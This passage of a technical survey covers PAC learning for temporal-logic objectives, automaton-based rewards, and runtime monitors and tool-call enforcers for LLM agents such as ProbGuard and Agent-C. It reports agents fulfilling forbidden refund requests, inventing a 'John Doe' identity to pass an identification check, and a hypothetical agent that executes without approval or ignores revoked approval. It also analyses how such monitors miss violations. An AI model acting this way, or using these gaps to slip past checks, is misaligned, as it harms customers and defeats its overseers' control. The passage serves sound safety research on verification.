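A user who knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities can also get a guarantee, because the program can then calculate how many samples it needs. The guarantee fails if the system has a transition whose probability is below that bound.

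*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different parameter, the *ε-recurrence time*. For a Markov chain, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some bottom component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all memoryless policies. The first T steps of a run usually show how it will behave from then on. For the original agent and ε = 0.05, T is about ten steps.

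Their algorithm starts by treating every action in every state as unknown and assumes that unknown actions lead to success with probability 1, so it tries them. Once it has sampled an action k times in a state, it treats that action as known and uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when its current best policy can reach only known actions within T steps. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the size of the MDP, 1/ε and 1/δ.

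The researchers tested it on a small grid where a robot has to visit two squares infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the maximum with 90% confidence. The formula for k gives about 71 million samples for each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total, and the program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, and on another small model far fewer samples were usually enough, so the bound is very conservative.

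Kueffner and colleagues list this algorithm among those that use their permitted error repeatedly. But as published, it estimates the probabilities of each action only once, after exactly k samples, so the objection does not seem to apply. The proof does have a smaller gap, because it bounds the error for each possible next state separately and then assumes that all these bounds hold at once. Closing the gap on the grid would take about a third more samples.

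A user rarely knows T. In the two-MDP construction, T is about 3/p for ε = 0.05, so estimating T requires information about the unknown p. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound on T from the smallest transition probability, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, it is more than 700 billion steps.

One can also change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective that gives each run a numerical score is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H states have scores within ε of each other. An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so it meets this condition only if, for some fixed H, the first H states of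 any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. Discounted rewards meet it because later rewards count for less and less. The theorem covers a discounted variant of LTL and several kinds of reward built from automata, but a policy that is best for one of these objectives may not be best for the original formula.

### Turning an automaton into a reward

Most reinforcement learning programs maximise a sum of rewards. To train one to satisfy an LTL formula, we can run an automaton alongside the system and reward the program for visiting the automaton's accepting states. Xuan and colleagues examine a common scheme for Büchi automata, which uses two discount factors, γ_B and γ. In an accepting state, the program receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ_B. In any other state, it receives nothing, and later rewards are multiplied by γ.

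Suppose first that γ = 1. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often has a total reward of

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

A run that visits accepting states only n times earns a total reward of 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which approaches 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The expected total reward therefore approaches the probability that a run satisfies the formula. For any fixed γ_B, though, some runs that violate the formula earn a large reward. If γ_B = 0.99, a run that visits accepting states only 100 times earns 0.63.

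If γ is below 1, the reward also depends on how quickly the agent finishes. Suppose the person catches some of the agent's mistakes, so that an approved execution does harm with probability 0.01 instead of 0.02. For F done, asking until the person approves is the better policy, with a success probability of 0.99 against 0.98 for executing at once. But with γ = 0.99, the expected reward is about 0.96 for executing at once and only 0.94 for asking, because asking takes longer. Asking has the higher expected reward only if γ is above about 0.9966. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object to such schemes because the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

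Setting γ = 1 avoids this bias, but a program that learns by solving equations for the values of states can then get wrong values. In a three-state example from Xuan and colleagues, one action in the initial state leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and both repeat forever. The accepting state has the value 1. The equation for the rejecting state is V = V, as it was for "harm" in the equations for F done, so any number solves it. If the program arrives at V = 2, it chooses the wrong action. Xuan and colleagues proved that the solution is unique and correct if every state in a rejecting bottom component has the value 0. Several earlier papers had set γ = 1 without discussing this condition.

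### Learning that never stops

Some recent algorithms need neither a known lower bound nor a changed objective, but they guarantee only that the policy becomes optimal in the limit, with no bound on the number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm for optimizing the probability of reaching a target. The problem for any LTL formula reduces to this one.

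Their algorithm works in stages. Stage k assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the maximum, with an error probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, provided the assumption is correct. The assumption is correct from some stage on. Since there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, 1/2ᵏ also eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, and from then on only an optimal policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the maximum. The error probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many stages produce a policy that isn't optimal.

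With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies after some stage. In the two-MDP construction with p equal to one in a million, the guess becomes right at stage 20. But p is unknown, so the algorithm can't detect that it has reached that stage.

The staged algorithm's model of the system takes memory for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal's Quasar stores only one value and one counter for each action in each state. The value estimates the probability of reaching the target. After each step, Quasar moves this estimate part of the way towards the best value in the next state, without a discount. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version that updates each run's values from the last step backwards found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the model-based method.

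Chang and Bansal proved that Quasar's values almost surely converge to the true probabilities, provided the MDP has no end components except in its final states. The agent that can wait in "work" doesn't meet this condition. One can collapse such end components first, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible.

The proof also assumes that learning continues forever, but the published pseudocode stops after the first run in which no value changes by more than a small threshold. All values for non-final states start at 0. If the agent is learning to satisfy F done and its first run ends in "harm", no value changes, and the program stops with an estimate of 0 for every action.

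## How are these logics used to specify safe behaviour of AI agents?

Temporal logic suits robots because their engineers already describe tasks in terms of places, sensor readings and a fixed list of actions. A typical mission is to inspect three sensors in any order while staying out of a forbidden area x:

F s₁ ∧ F s₂ ∧ F s₃ ∧ G ¬x.

Given an MDP of the robot and its surroundings, a model checker can compute the policy most likely to satisfy this formula. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robots that already use probabilistic model checking outside the laboratory. Mobile robots in offices and care homes repeat the computation as their map of the building changes. In a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks, the computed policies did better than the existing hand-designed ones.

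### A car at a yellow light

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, tested a monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with control rules written by people. While the simulated car drives, the monitor predicts whether it will break a traffic law. One of the laws, for yellow lights, became the formula

G((yellow ∧ stop line ahead) → F≤100 stopped).

One step is a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, so the car has ten seconds to stop.

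The model is a Markov chain whose states record a few conditions the researchers chose, such as the colour of the light and whether the car is moving. They estimated its probabilities from 30 recorded drives per scenario. To keep track of the deadline, they formed the product of the chain with a small automaton that starts a countdown when the car approaches a yellow light without stopping. If the car stops in time, the automaton returns to its idle state. If the countdown runs out, it enters a "violation" state and stays there. The law then becomes G ¬violation, and PRISM can compute its probability from the current state of the product.

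The monitor gives a warning when this probability falls below a threshold θ. For five of the seven scenarios, these are the average numbers of seconds between the warning and the violation, along with the share of safe drives that set off a false alarm:

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
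| red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| *false alarms* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but it has little value because every safe drive also set off an alarm at that threshold. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation, and the monitor needs about a tenth of a second to compute its answer.

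The yellow-light result is also less impressive than it looks. The warning came at the same moment for all three thresholds, so the predicted probability either dropped from at least 0.7 to below 0.3 in one step or was below 0.3 from the start. The warning also came more than ten seconds before the violation, when the car did not yet have a duty to stop. Wang and colleagues took their scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations, so a chain learned from such drives may predict a violation mainly because that scenario usually ends in one.

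### Agents that come without a model

An agent driven by a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and acts by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an order. Nobody designs its states, and its next action can depend on everything in the conversation so far. To apply temporal logic to it, somebody has to choose atomic propositions, write the formula, and obtain either a model of the agent or at least a log of its current run. The system also needs a useful way to respond when a check fails, because simply stopping the agent leaves its task unfinished.

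For household agents, Wang and colleagues use the same method as for cars. In their main example, the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard handles this requirement in four steps:

1. It reduces each moment in the agent's logs to three conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. This gives at most eight abstract states, one of which is unsafe.
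2. It counts the steps between these states. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps from "stove off, in the kitchen", which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every step that the designers consider possible, because a step missing from the logs may still happen. After 20 visits to a state with four possible successors, a step that never occurred gets the probability 1/24, or about 4%.
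3. While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the value of P[G ¬unsafe] from the current state.
4. It steps in if this value is below θ, or in other words, if the risk is above 1 − θ. One version ends the task. Another adds a warning to the agent's prompt, with the rule, the current state and the step that creates the risk, and lets the agent choose again.

The agent in the experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and carried out simulated household tasks:

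| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Without a monitor, the percentages for unsafe behaviour and task completion add up to 100%, which suggests that each task ended in one or the other. With the strictest stopping rule, about 87% of tasks ended in neither, so most of the gain in safety came from the agent doing nothing. The warning was a better compromise because it cut unsafe behaviour by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

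Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 logged runs for the household models, but they used 30. The monitor was evidently still useful, but its probabilities lack the statistical guarantee that the method offers in principle.

### Does the next step depend only on the abstract state?

Even 100,000 runs would limit only the sampling error. A Markov chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as a threat to their results but do not test it.

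Their stove example violates it. An agent that has been out of the kitchen for one minute and an agent that has been out for nine are in the same abstract state, in which the stove is on, the agent is away and the time limit has not passed. The chain assigns both the same risk, although the second agent has only one minute left to return. The driving model avoids this problem because its automaton counts down the remaining steps.

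The agent's history can matter in less obvious ways. Suppose an agent that should ask before executing becomes impatient after a refusal, and the logs contain these visits to "work":

| | Visits | Executes without asking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any refusal | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| after a refusal | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| together | 1,400 | 180 | 13% |

A chain with a single "work" state uses 13% throughout, so the monitor overstates the risk at first and understates it threefold later, when it matters. More logs of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong number.

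Designers can test for this by grouping the visits to each state according to what came before and comparing the next steps, as in the table. If the next steps differ between groups by more than chance would explain, the designers can add a proposition such as "has received a refusal". But the test finds only the dependencies that somebody thinks to check, and a language model's next step can depend on any earlier part of the conversation.

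Wang and colleagues learn the chain before deployment, from an agent that never receives the monitor's warnings, and do not update it afterwards. Because a warning is supposed to change what the agent does next, the chain no longer describes the agent after a warning. The measured drop from 40.63% to 14.07% doesn't depend on the chain being accurate, so it is better evidence than any of the predicted probabilities.

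### Checking every tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, manage without a model of the agent. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. One rule for a customer-service agent is that it must identify the customer before it looks up an order. In LTL this is roughly

¬(¬identify U lookup),

which rules out a lookup with no identification before it. Agent-C's own language can also compare data, so the rule can require that the order belongs to the customer whom the agent identified.

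When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log of earlier calls and translates the log and the rules into a formula of first-order logic. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the log could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up to the tool's name and regenerate from there, but it has to resend the whole prompt to models available only through a company's servers.

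A rule such as "the agent must later close every file it opens" never blocks the agent from opening a file, because the agent could still close it later. Agent-C checks the rule when the agent tries to finish, and marks the session as an error if a file is still open. For such rules, the guarantee therefore covers only sessions that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. In the ordinary tasks, agents with Agent-C always followed the policy. The other results were as follows:

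| Model and domain | Followed the policy without Agent-C | Completed within the policy without Agent-C | Completed within the policy with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
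| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The evaluation also included 17 adversarial tasks per domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 23.5% of these tasks in the shop and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%. For GPT-5, the figures were 70.6% and 3.9%. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request. The paper's headline figures for how often models followed the policy without Agent-C, 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5, average over ordinary and adversarial tasks.

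A program that blocks every call that breaks the rules should produce perfect policy-following. The rise in completed tasks is more informative. An agent whose call is blocked gets another attempt, and often finds a permitted way to finish. Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with blocking, up from 333 without it.

Agent-C could guarantee that the agent from the earlier sections never executes without approval, however often it tries. But Agent-C could not prevent the harm that results from 2% of approved executions, because it happens after the call. Judging whether that risk is acceptable requires knowing its probability.

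### What happens after a block

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. In one of its main findings, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely, which seems discouraging for enforcement.

The finding comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench. Their verifier was not a logical checker. The same language model that ran the agent also read each proposed action and compared it with the policy. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed:

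| Model and domain | Safely, no verifier | Safely, with verifier | Unsafely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings, although Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The verifier and an added planning stage together increased the number of tokens the agent processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

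The 94% comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the usual violation was an invented identifier. One customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted this. An audit found violations of this type in 93.7% of the model's shop episodes. It is hard to see how a verifier could have stopped 94% of all violations in the same setting, unless the two figures measure different things.

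Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are further evidence that blocking does not always prevent completion. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the ordinary shop tasks without violating the policy, although it is no larger than GLM-4-9B. The comparison is rough, because Sah and colleagues checked strictly for invented identifiers, while Agent-C's score covers only the rules that its developers encoded.

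Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest rating, "very low", on a four-level scale for evidence borrowed from medicine. This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven claims, which include the ProbGuard and Agent-C results and the verifier finding, each rest on one or two studies. When the researchers repeated their search to check their selection, they found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed. The survey also gives ProbGuard's completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but the actual rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the rate without a monitor.

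### From English to a formula

Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated only 24.8% of task descriptions correctly, and the best model trained for the task only 34.2%. The benchmark tests translation into a language for describing planning problems, not into temporal logic, and their survey took the figures from an earlier survey.

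Newer models do much better on LTL. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two of them in one run each and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
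| 1,992 sentences with deeply nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

One translator that turns instructions into formulas is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. It fills in a formula by answering multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction mentions a place to avoid, so its output is always well-formed. It was correct in 80.0%, 66.3% and 95.4% of cases.

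The nested sentences come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which found that success falls as formulas get larger, nest more deeply or need bigger automata. The length of the English sentence predicted success less reliably.

Results also depend heavily on how much the translator must infer. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a system built on GPT-4o reproduced the reference formula exactly in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases on three benchmarks of short, regular formulas. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where translators had to consider context, GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and 14.7% with five. The paper's own system produced a well-formed formula in 93.7% of cases, but one with the right meaning in only 27.8%.

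Much of the difficulty in translating instructions into LTL lies in matching words to the right propositions of the system. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier translators chose the right operators in 95% to 100% of cases, but succeeded in only 39% to 74% when they also had to choose the right propositions. Smaller models also make errors in the logic itself. In *LTLGuard* (2026), Mistral-7B improved from 7.1% to 40.0% when the program restricted its output to LTL's grammar and gave it similar examples.

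Small error rates add up over a whole specification. If each of ten requirements independently has a 97.2% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all ten are correct is 75%. If each has a 74% chance, the chance that all ten are correct falls to 5%.

### Satisfied, but not as intended

A system can satisfy a well-formed formula and still fail the requirement the formula was meant to express. For example, a car that drives through a yellow light and stops in a queue eight seconds later satisfies the yellow-light formula, because the formula requires the car to stop soon but doesn't specify where. Adding a proposition for "before the stop line" would fix this. The formula also rules out acceptable behaviour, since a driver who continues because they are too close to the line to brake safely violates it.

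Propositions can also fail to match the facts they are meant to represent. Agent-C treats a customer as identified if a lookup by email address returns an account that owns the order, so anyone who knows the customer's email address passes this test. The agent that tried "John Doe" likewise made a lookup that succeeded without identifying anyone. A checker that reads only the proposition "identified" would report no violation in either case.

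A formula containing an implication can also hold for the wrong reason. G(revoked → X ¬execute) requires that an agent not execute in the step after a person revokes approval. If the software never sets "revoked" to true, perhaps because of a misspelt name, the formula holds on every run. Verification researchers call such a formula *vacuously* true. Beer and colleagues at IBM, who published a method for detecting the problem in 1997, reported that typically about 20% of formulas were true in this way in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real mistake. The simplest safeguard is to check the probability of F revoked as well. If it is 0, the original result is no evidence that the agent respects a revocation.

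An implication can meet a high probability bound mostly because its condition rarely holds. Suppose a person revokes approval in 1% of runs and the agent ignores this every time. The agent still satisfies P≥0.99[G(revoked → X ¬execute)], although it fails whenever the rule applies. A better measure is the conditional probability that the agent complies given that a person revokes approval, which is 0 in this example.

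The time horizon can also be wrong. An unbounded G ¬harm has probability 0 for any agent with a recurring risk, as calculated earlier for repeated tasks. A short bound, however, can leave out the period in which harm is likely. Bounds that count steps also change meaning with the system's speed. If engineers halve Apollo's control cycle to 0.05 seconds, the same formula F≤100 allows five seconds to stop instead of ten.

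A person reviewing the formula can catch some of these errors, but *Little Tricky Logic* found misconceptions about LTL among researchers as well as learners. It may be easier to review example runs, some that satisfy the formula and some that violate it. Someone who has never seen LTL can tell that a run in which the car drives through a red light should violate the formula.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

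Some researchers want to extend this approach to the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that such systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee would need a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* would then prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bound the probability that it doesn't. The world model, specification and verifier correspond to the MDP, formula and checker in probabilistic model checking.

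The argument for guarantees is that tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, and a capable system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester thought of. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's inner workings, if the verifier checks each proposed action or plan instead of the network that produced it.

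The main objection is that nobody can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about threats such as engineered pandemics would require models of biology and society, and data about their current state, far beyond anything available. ProbGuard's stove model supports this objection on a small scale. It has at most eight states and leaves out how long the agent has been away.

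The model used to check an AI doesn't have to be exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. If designers don't know a probability, they can use an interval, and if they don't know how a person will react, they can leave the reaction open and check the worst case. The guarantee holds for every probability and reaction the model allows. But the more the model leaves open, the weaker the guarantee becomes. If it allows a person to do anything after reading the AI's advice, the worst case is a catastrophe, so only an AI that gives no advice passes the check.

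Another reply is to limit the AI to tasks for which good models exist, such as controlling a power grid, and to monitor whether observations stay within the model's predictions. If they don't, a simpler controller takes over. This works only if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and the simpler controller is safe, which are further assumptions about the real world.

These replies are most convincing where an AI can act only in a few well-understood ways. Agent-C can enforce its rules because a customer-service agent changes orders only through a short list of tools, whose effects the developers know. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI that advises a government or writes software for others to run.
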